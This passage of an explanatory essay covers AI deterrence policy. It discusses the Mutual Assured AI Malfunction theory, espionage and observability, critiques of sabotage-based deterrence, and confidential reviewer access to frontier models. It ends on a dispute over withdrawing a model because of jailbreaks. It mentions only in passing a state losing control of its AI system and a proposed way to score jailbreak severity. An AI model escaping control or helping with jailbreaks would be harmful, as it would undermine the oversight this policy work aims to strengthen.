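Secrecy between countries can also be dangerous. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs in 1961 helped show that the Soviets had only a handful and that the United States was ahead. A government that cannot see a rival's AI projects may similarly overestimate the rival's progress and race to catch up when it is not behind.

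*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a theory of deterrence on this kind of mutual observation. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They argue that a state far ahead in AI could dominate its rivals or lose control of its own system, and that its rivals would accept neither. The rivals could respond first with covert cyberattacks on the project, then with open attacks on its power supply or data centres. Large data centres are hard to hide or protect, which makes the threat credible and gives each state a reason not to bid for dominance.

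In the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, espionage has a stabilising role. A state that can see that a rival's project is still modest has less reason to attack it, and a state planning a bid for dominance has to expect that others will notice. If security kept out all foreign spies, each side would have to guess what the other was doing.

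MAIM is compatible with strong protection for model weights, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want so that terrorists and other rogue actors cannot get them. But an insider who can report on a training run may also be able to copy the resulting weights, and a developer that discovers the insider will find it hard to tell whether they came to report or to steal.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could see enough for the theory to work. Arnold points out that intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm, and that a breakthrough could come too quickly for anyone to respond. METR's finding supports this objection, because satellite photographs of Anthropic's data centres cannot show that AI is doing more of the research inside them.

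Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney (2025) argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* that AI improves gradually, so no obvious moment calls for sabotage, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. They add that sabotage might only delay the project. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja have replied that deterrence can work without perfectly clear red lines or perfect intelligence. That is true of some past rivalries, but the less each side knows about the other's progress, the more likely it is to attack by mistake or wait too long.

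Publishing assessments of AI developers is one safer way to provide some of this information than tolerating spies. METR published its estimate of Anthropic's progress, so officials in Beijing can read it without recruiting a spy. However, they may not believe the estimate because the best evidence for it is missing. The United States also has no comparable public assessment of Chinese developers based on their internal data.

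### Confidential access for reviewers

A developer can take a middle course between full publication and full secrecy by showing sensitive material to a few vetted reviewers who agree not to disclose it. METR's assessment and Britain's check of the cryptographic findings both worked roughly this way. The executive order of 2 June gave the practice official support. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before releasing it to other partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The framework is to include requirements for nondisclosure and intellectual property protection, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

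A few reviewers with good access can sometimes replace many with little. Suppose ten outside groups read a published paper about a safeguard and each has a 10% chance of spotting a serious flaw. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one finds it is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, or 65%

Now suppose the developer publishes nothing but lets two vetted groups examine its internal tests, which gives each a 40% chance. The probability is almost the same:

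1 − 0.6² = 0.64, or 64%

These figures are invented, and two groups that the developer chose may well miss the same flaws. If they always do, the second group adds nothing and the chance falls to 40%. Letting somebody other than the developer choose one of the groups would help.

The developer usually decides what reviewers see and what they may publish. A reviewer who depends on the developer's goodwill for the next assessment may be reluctant to embarrass it. METR at least made clear that it had relied on evidence it could not show. A stronger arrangement would set the grounds for redaction in advance and let a third party settle disputes over redactions.

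Each reviewer is another person a spy could recruit. Having reviewers work on the developer's own computers reduces that risk, but they will still remember what they learn. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked better ways of auditing AI companies and systems seventh among security priorities.

A government can approve a model before release and still change its mind afterward. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Lutnick sent his letter three days after the launch. New evidence can justify a reversal, but Anthropic and the government had not agreed on how to measure whether a jailbreak is serious enough to take a model off the market. Anthropic has since proposed a measure with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it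 helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to discover.
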